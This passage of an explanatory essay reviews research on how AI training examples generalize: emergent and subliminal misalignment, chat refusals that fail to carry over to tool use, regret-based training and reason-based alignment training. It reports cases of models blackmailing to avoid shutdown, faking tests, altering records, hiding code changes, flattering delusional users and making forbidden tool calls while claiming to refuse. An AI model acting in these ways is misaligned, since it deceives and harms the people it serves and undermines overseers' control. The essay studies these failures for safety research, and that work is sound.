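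Domingues and colleagues found some evidence that language models trained on good examples behave well elsewhere. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen harmful datasets, and for twelve of these they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. They tested every model on up to 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice, excluding items on the subject the model was trained on. The control models showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so fine-tuning on a narrow subject was not enough to cause it. However, the researchers trained each model only once on each dataset. The starting models had also already learned to be helpful, so they did not need to learn much from the good answers.

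Askin and colleagues tested whether good examples could correct a model that had already been trained to misbehave. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). They first trained a model on bad answers from one combination, such as medical tutoring. The resulting misbehaviour spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. They then trained the model on good answers from a single combination. Most combinations brought misbehaviour close to zero on a broad set of prompts, whichever task the bad answers came from.

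Here the good examples generalized even more widely than the bad ones. One likely reason is that the models had extensive safety training before the experiment, so a little good data could restore what they had already learned. That is useful to a developer who wants to repair a model, but it doesn't explain how the original safety training generalized.

### Harmless data from a bad source

A careful reader could have spotted the bad examples in the experiments on emergent misalignment, but *subliminal learning* can happen even when nobody could spot them. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They throw out anything that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers and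 fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it produces. Training the student to reproduce those numbers can also shift what the student says about animals. Researchers had earlier traced the effect to the places where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different digits, and it disappeared when they left those places out of the training.

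Nief and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on how the student learns. They used LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. The *rank* of the addition controls how complicated it can be. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student and a teacher that loved wolves, the share of answers that mentioned wolves changed as follows:

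| Training | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| None | 8.9% |
| LoRA, rank 2 | 1.0% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 20.8% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 50.4% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 37.1% |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 10.3% |

The effect vanished when they trained all of the model's parameters. At rank 32, it also largely disappeared when they tested the student without the system prompt it had seen in training, and the student named wolves in only 12.9% of answers. The lists of numbers, which never mention an animal, therefore underdetermined the student's favourite animal, and a technical setting decided it. But the lists were not neutral, because they carried a trace of the teacher's preference that people cannot see.

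Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile, but other findings suggest that it occurs in more than one narrow setup. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the teacher and student need not share starting parameters, original training text, size or architecture. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the effect extends to image generators that use the student to read their prompts, which draw the teacher's animal more often. However, the teacher mostly transmits the idea of a cat, and it makes little difference whether the teacher loves or hates cats.

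Askin and colleagues tested misalignment, a more serious trait than a favourite animal. They first used bad answers to make the teacher models misaligned. The teachers then answered ordinary, harmless prompts, and another model filtered out any misaligned answers. The table shows the average share of misaligned answers in the experiments with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
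| Before any of this training | 6.7% |
| Misaligned teacher | 83.3% |
| Student trained on the teacher's answers to general prompts | 57.6% |
| Student trained on the teacher's answers to mathematics problems | 25.6% |

An automatic filter could miss subtly bad advice in the general answers, which may explain part of the large increase there. This explanation is less plausible for mathematics. In another version, the student was trained on correct reference solutions to the mathematics problems, which the teacher had not written. It was trained to match the probabilities that the misaligned teacher gave to each possible next word, and 21.8% of its answers were still misaligned afterwards.

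People therefore cannot always tell whether a training example is good by reading it, and may also need to know which model produced it. The risk is greatest for developers who train one model on another's output. A well-behaved teacher can also pass on its good behaviour, and in these experiments it returned misaligned students almost to their original behaviour.

### Refusing in chat and acting through tools

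The failures so far involved a flaw in the reasoning, the data, the feedback or the source. A language model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in conversation faces a different problem when it becomes an agent. It can now make *tool calls*, which are commands that other software carries out, such as looking up a patient's record or sending a payment. A model that learned "never help with harm" and one that learned "write a refusal when someone asks for harm in a chat" behave the same way in every ordinary conversation, but they can behave differently once they have tools.

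Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, thinks a gap like this explains much of the bad behaviour it saw when it tested Claude 4 models as agents. It also considered whether it had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and whether the behaviour had spread from training meant to improve the model's abilities, but it concluded that gaps in its safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all the data it used to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was standard chat without tools. This had been enough for earlier models that people mostly talked to, but in the agent tests the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from its original training text.

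This is the developer's own account of a complicated training process, but it matches the original objection more closely than any other case here. The examples covered one kind of situation, and the model behaved badly in another kind that they didn't cover.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how often refusals carry over from chat to tool use. They gave five open models the same harmful requests with and without tools, in finance, healthcare, education and law. They used twenty fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected data or falsely filled in an approval field. The table shows how often each model refused in chat, and how often it made an unsafe call on a request it had refused. The last two columns show how the rate of unsafe calls after a refusal depended on the system prompt.

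| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | With a neutral prompt | With a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Most refusals carried over in four of the models, and about half did in Qwen3-14B. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The requests with tools also named specific tools, so their wording differed a little from the chat version. The experiment did not control how the five models had learned to refuse, so it cannot show that training only on chat caused the gap.

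More capable models have the problem too. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and searched 17,420 results for cases in which a model refused in words but made a forbidden tool call in the same interaction. In one case, the model requested and exported patient records while writing that it had to follow data protection protocols. All six models produced such cases at least occasionally. Even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorized, 219 cases occurred.

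The researchers judged a model's words only after it had finished using its tools. In some of the 219 cases, the model may therefore have looked up the records and then declined to pass them on. That is better than handing them over, but if the tool had sent a payment, refusing afterwards would have been too late. Blocking the forbidden calls did not discourage the models from attempting them.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports more hopeful results from a controlled experiment. The researchers fine-tuned models on plain-text refusals with no tool calls, then measured how often the models used a tool for a harmful request. Mistral-Nemo-12B improved most, with a drop of 61.5 percentage points, followed by Hermes-3 with 54.8 and Llama-3.1-8B with 19.6. All three still used tools for harmless requests. Llama-3.2-3B also became safer, but it started to hold back on harmless requests too.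 This was a small pilot with one random seed per model, but it shows that good chat examples can improve how a model uses tools, and that some models benefit much more than others.

### Where good behaviour has carried over

Language models have also generalized well from incomplete examples. In 2022 OpenAI reported on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that it had trained mostly on English instructions. The model sometimes followed instructions in other languages and could answer questions about computer code, although its training included very few examples of either. It often replied in English when it should not have, but it had still learned something broader than "follow instructions written in English", a rule that would have fitted nearly all of the training data. It already knew other languages from its original training text, so the examples only had to teach it what to do with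 them.

Newer models have also improved in agent tests. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, a model working for a fictional company has the chance to blackmail someone, for instance to avoid being shut down. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's account of its later training, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. That later training included the reasons for good behaviour. Anthropic also reports improvements in its broader automated tests.

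The drop from 96% to zero shows that a bad tendency in unusual situations need not be permanent. But a perfect score on a well-known test is weaker evidence about situations the developers have not thought of. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic still treats the problem as unsolved. More recent tests for misbehaviour, described on Anthropic's alignment blog, covered a wider range of simulated jobs. In these tests, agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

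The online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book apply the barn-painter argument to this mixed record. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* argues that only unusual cases can distinguish an AI with odd drives from one that deeply wants to help. The resources list many such cases that look bad, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, faked tests by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and extreme flattery by ChatGPT after an update.

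The logic is sound, as it was for the agent in the maze, but the list does not show that good examples produced strange drives. Feedback that rewarded users' approval or passing tests would be expected to produce flattery and faked tests. According to Anthropic, the blackmail came from a gap in the examples, and later training eliminated it in that test. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the training only moved the problem elsewhere. The more recent failures neither confirm that nor rule it out.

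The most interesting case in the resources is ChatGPT's treatment of delusional users. Asked in the abstract, ChatGPT will say that encouraging a user's delusions is harmful, yet it has done so in long conversations with vulnerable people. The resources suggest that it may lose track of what it knows after hours of conversation, or that it may be pursuing some particular kind of user satisfaction instead. A reminder partway through the conversation should help if it has lost track, but should help less if it is pursuing the user's satisfaction, especially when the user would not welcome the change.

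## Which changes to the examples or the training narrow the gap?

Anthropic's later training eliminated the blackmail in its test, and moving the coin in 2% of levels largely fixed the CoinRun agent. An easy reply to the objection is therefore to use better examples. A change to the training can help by adding information that rules out some unwanted rules. It can also change the learner's inductive bias, making the intended rule more likely even though others still fit the examples. If neither works, it can limit what the system does when the right rule is in doubt.

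### More varied examples

One picture of a ripe tomato high on the plant ruled out more rules than any number of June pictures could, and such a picture is still far more useful when some labels are wrong. Suppose the greenhouse workers mislabel one tomato in twenty. A ripe tomato high on the plant then gets the label "pick" with a probability of 0.95 if ripeness is the rule behind the labels and 0.05 if height is. One such picture labelled "pick" therefore favours ripeness by 19 to 1, and two favour it by 361 to 1. A ripe tomato low on the plant gets that label with a probability of 0.95 under either rule, so even ten thousand of those pictures would not change the odds.

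Variety might also help the agent that kept following its partner into penalties. Shah and colleagues report that the researchers who built it suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it learns which ones to follow.

But developers have to know what to vary. In the story about Alice's social life, the AI learned to book restaurants because nothing before the pandemic had required anything else. Shah and colleagues call a feature that never changes during training "fixed", and every training set has many. Their examples include the absence of a major world war, cheap clean water in rich countries, and quantum computers not having replaced ordinary ones. A system's goal may depend on any of these without anyone noticing. Developers often miss the relevant variety even in image classification, a much simpler task. Shah and colleagues also worry about a world with many powerful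 AI systems. A change in one fixed feature could make a few of them fail, and those failures could change the world further and cause others to fail.

More varied training examples can help even when they don't closely match the new situation. *Teaching Claude why* describes an experiment with *honeypot* tests, which give a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. Anthropic started with training conversations in which users made harmful requests. It kept the requests the same but added descriptions of tools that were no use for them, and made the system prompts more varied. With these changes, the model improved faster on the honeypot tests, in which it acts through tools. Anthropic knew to add tools because it had already found the gap in testing.

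Good examples may also come too late. Brown and Young trained maze agents in two stages, and the agents kept some of their preferences from the first stage. If larger systems do the same, developers can't count on corrective examples to erase what a model learned earlier.

More varied examples help because an example for which two rules give different results can rule out one of them. They don't make claim A false, because the remaining rules can still differ in situations nobody has thought to include.

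### Training on the worst cases

Designers may not have to find the separating cases themselves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let a program search for the levels on which an agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. This shortfall is called *regret*. For a policy π in a level θ, it is

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the average reward a policy earns in that level, and the maximum is over all possible policies π′.

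Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes and elsewhere in the other 1%, and a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching it. One mouse always goes to the corner. Another goes for the cheese wherever it is, but gets lost 3% of the time.

| Policy | Reward, cheese in corner | Reward, cheese elsewhere | Average in training | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
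| Go to the cheese, clumsily | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so it favours the mouse that goes to the corner. *Minimax regret* training instead minimizes the policy's largest regret, which favours the clumsy mouse.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimizing a policy's largest regret protects against goal misgeneralization. If training brings the largest regret to within ε of the lowest value any policy could achieve, the policy's average reward is within ε of the best possible in every mix of levels, however different from the training mix. In their main setting, the agent can see the whole level, so some policy could play every level perfectly, and the lowest achievable value is zero. The trained policy then has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore also on average in any mix.

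The designers must be able to train the agent in the levels that expose the proxy, with a reward that is correct there, but they don't need to know what the proxy is or which levels those are. The search has to find the worst levels, and the guarantee weakens if the search is imperfect or the agent can't see the whole level.

Searching for high regret works better than searching for low reward when some mazes can't be solved. If walls seal off the cheese in one maze, every policy gets zero reward there, so a method that tries to raise the lowest reward can't rank one policy above another. The regret in that maze is also zero, because no policy could do better, so a search for high regret skips it and selects mazes where the mouse could improve.

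In the experiments, a program estimated the agent's regret in many levels, stored the levels with the highest regret, and had the agent practise on them. A more advanced version also made small random changes to the stored levels. In the corner maze, standard training failed until about 10% of the levels had the cheese outside the corner, while every version of the regret method succeeded with 1%. The best version succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals.

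But the best version calculated the highest possible reward in each level exactly, which is feasible only in very simple worlds. The more realistic versions used the highest reward the agent had ever earned in the level. With this estimate, the more advanced version did worse than standard training in the keys-and-chests game, where the separating levels had ten keys and only three chests. If the agent has never opened more than one chest in a level, the program takes one chest as the maximum and estimates no regret, although two chests are still closed. The less effective versions also failed once separating levels became rare enough. If there are none at all, the program can find one only if its random changes can create it. When the researchers allowed such changes, the method could still prevent the failure.

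Of these methods, this one comes closest to a guarantee under a distribution shift. It adds information by collecting correct rewards in the situations where the agent does worst. The guarantee covers only situations that the designers can produce and score correctly, so claim A still holds for the original examples. To protect Alice, the designers would have needed a simulator that could produce a pandemic, and a reward that reflected what she would want during one.

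### Keeping several goals open

A learner can also keep several rules that fit the examples and compare them when something new turns up. Training several networks from different random seeds may not produce different rules, since the CoinRun agents ran to the right whatever their seed. Some methods instead train one network with several outputs. Each output has to fit the labelled examples, but the training penalizes the outputs for agreeing on new, unlabelled examples. If the grower supplied unlabelled pictures from August, one output might follow ripeness and another height. A worker could then choose between them by labelling a single fruit on which they disagree.

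Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried a similar approach in *CoinRun* with a proprietary algorithm. They first trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. The algorithm compared the new images with those from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two. For another agent, a person looked at a typical winning image for each candidate and chose the coin. That agent then trained a little longer on the coin reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

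| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Average of the two candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| Reward chosen by a person | 71.7% |

One answer from a person clearly helped, but even the best agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. The result comes from one game, and the agent first had to explore levels of the new kind. If the coin had still been at the right-hand end in those 50 levels, they would not have distinguished the two candidate rewards. One answer was enough only because the algorithm had narrowed the choice to two rewards, one of which was right.

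The prudent agent needed no answer, but the result of averaging can depend on arbitrary details, such as the scale of the weights. Alice's real weights for cost, stops and night flights were [−1, −5, −3], and the assistant had learned [1, −5, 2]. Using their average, [0, −5, −0.5], the assistant would avoid the expensive night flight on the new menu, though it couldn't choose between the two daytime flights. Doubling the learned weights to [2, −10, 4] doesn't change how they rank any menu, but the average becomes [0.5, −7.5, 0.5], and the assistant books the expensive night flight again. Somebody has to decide how much each candidate counts, because Alice's past bookings can't determine that.

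The strictest option is to act only when all the candidates agree. If the right rule is among them, the system will never act against it. But Shah and colleagues warn that this may make a system too cautious, as it would the tomato robot. The sixteen rules that fit the June labels agree only on the situations in those labels and split evenly on every other one, so a robot that kept all sixteen would have to stop at every tomato of a new kind. Keeping fewer candidates would make the robot more useful, but it might then have discarded the right one, and the examples can't show whether it has. So requiring agreement doesn't refute claim A either.

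A system with only one rule could still ask for help whenever a situation seems unfamiliar. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents call on a supervisor, which consistently improved their results. The difficulty was knowing when to ask. Methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked only after the agent had already made mistakes. The researchers also found signs that the internal state did not represent the coin at all, and an agent like that cannot detect that the coin has moved. Asking for help can keep an agent from acting when it is unsure and give it new information, but only if it can detect that something is unfamiliar.

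### Asking a language model what might go wrong

A language model can detect a proxy that people may overlook. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tested this on the mouse that learns to run to the corner. They paused its training two-thirds of the way through and gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, 300 records of the mouse's runs. They told it that the mouse was supposed to reach the cheese and asked how this goal might fail to carry over to other settings. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 Turbo's answer included the fact that the training did not distinguish the cheese from its location.

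The researchers then let the mouse run in mazes with the cheese in random places, and GPT-4 chose the better run in each of about 1,800 pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to finish training the mouse in the original mazes. They tested ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in those mazes, and for seven of them the mouse generalized better than a normally trained one. It did no better when the region was so small that the cheese was always in the corner, because the new reward's penalty for running to the corner while the cheese was elsewhere never applied.

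GPT-4 could supervise a task that it couldn't do well itself. It was right 77% of the time when judging whether a path reached the cheese, but solved only 10% of the mazes it tried. Later models would probably be better at both. Finding the right proxy is harder than the 80% figure implies. The example answer that Nait El Barj and Sautory print lists the location of the cheese as one of eight possible problems, along with moving walls, irregular mazes and fake cheeses, and the researchers knew which one to act on.

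Like a good tester, the language model adds information by suggesting cases where the possible rules give different results and judging what happens in them. It can miss a proxy too, and its judgements are also examples that fit more than one rule.

### Training on reasons

An example usually shows what someone did but not why. In the honeypot tests, a refusal to blackmail fits at least three rules: "never blackmail anyone", "respect other people" and "stick to the task you were given". An action with an explanation fits fewer rules than the action alone. The explanation can also supply the considerations that, on Yudkowsky's account, labels leave out.

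Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of Anthropic's honeypot tests, which tempt a model to misbehave. Anthropic first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI always resisted the temptation, but this only reduced misbehaviour to 15%. Anthropic then generated new answers with an added instruction, such as to work openly within established rules, and removed the instruction before training on them. These answers discussed the ethics of the situation more often, and training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. Azarbal and colleagues had used the same procedure with a bad instruction.

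In another dataset, which was much less like the tests, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this data reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, the same level reached with 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. It also improved the model's behaviour on a broader automated assessment more than the test-like scenarios did. Training close to the test can therefore be risky, because it may remove the visible failure without removing the tendency behind it.

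However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasons, because the better answers may have differed in other ways too. The advice dataset also depended heavily on one step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants it to behave. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%. Anthropic also says these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

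Developers can also teach a model reasons before it sees any examples of the task, by training it on documents that describe how an AI should behave. This is called *alignment midtraining*. When Anthropic trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In other experiments, the benefits of this training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

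OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports less success. OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents in which AIs made good choices, including their reasons for avoiding the alternative. It trained a second model on documents about AIs that made bad choices, and a third on neither. All three then learned mathematics, programming and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the first model behaved best and the second worst. On most of the more realistic chat tests, the first two behaved about equally well, and when the models worked as agents, there was no significant difference between the three on average. OpenAI and Anthropic used different documents, and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, which Anthropic had combined with its documents. The two companies' results are therefore compatible, but OpenAI's show that describing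 good behaviour isn't always enough.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment, which shows that such documents can change what a model learns from examples, but also that examples easily override them. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that gives priority to crews that have had less work or by choosing the cheapest crew. They first trained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers. They then gave both models the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two rules later called for different choices, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.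 Both rules fit the examples equally well, so the inductive bias, which the documents had changed, decided which one each model adopted.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher violated the charter by choosing a cheaper crew. The first model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A developer who only talked to it would probably not have noticed the change in its choices. The strong effect of separating examples is useful when the examples are good, but a few bad ones can undo the effect of a great deal of explanation.

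Rules the model had only read about carried over weakly. In another experiment, the training examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, the largest model complied 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. The benefit shrank when the researchers also removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents. When reinforcement learning replaced the demonstrations, some models quoted the charter in their reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew. The setting is artificial, and the researchers ran most versions only once. Baines and colleagues also expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

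Reasons therefore add some information and change the inductive bias. They do not make claim A false, because a model can learn to give the right reasons in familiar situations and act on something else in new ones.

It is also hard to tell in advance which principles to teach. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models separately on each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution. They then measured how each model's choices shifted on 66 values, using dilemmas in which two values called for different actions. The similarity between the values' descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with these shifts, where 1 would be perfect, so reading the constitution would have given a developer almost no help in predicting which other values the training would strengthen or weaken. Comparing the model's internal activity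 when it applied the values gave much better predictions, with a correlation of 0.45.
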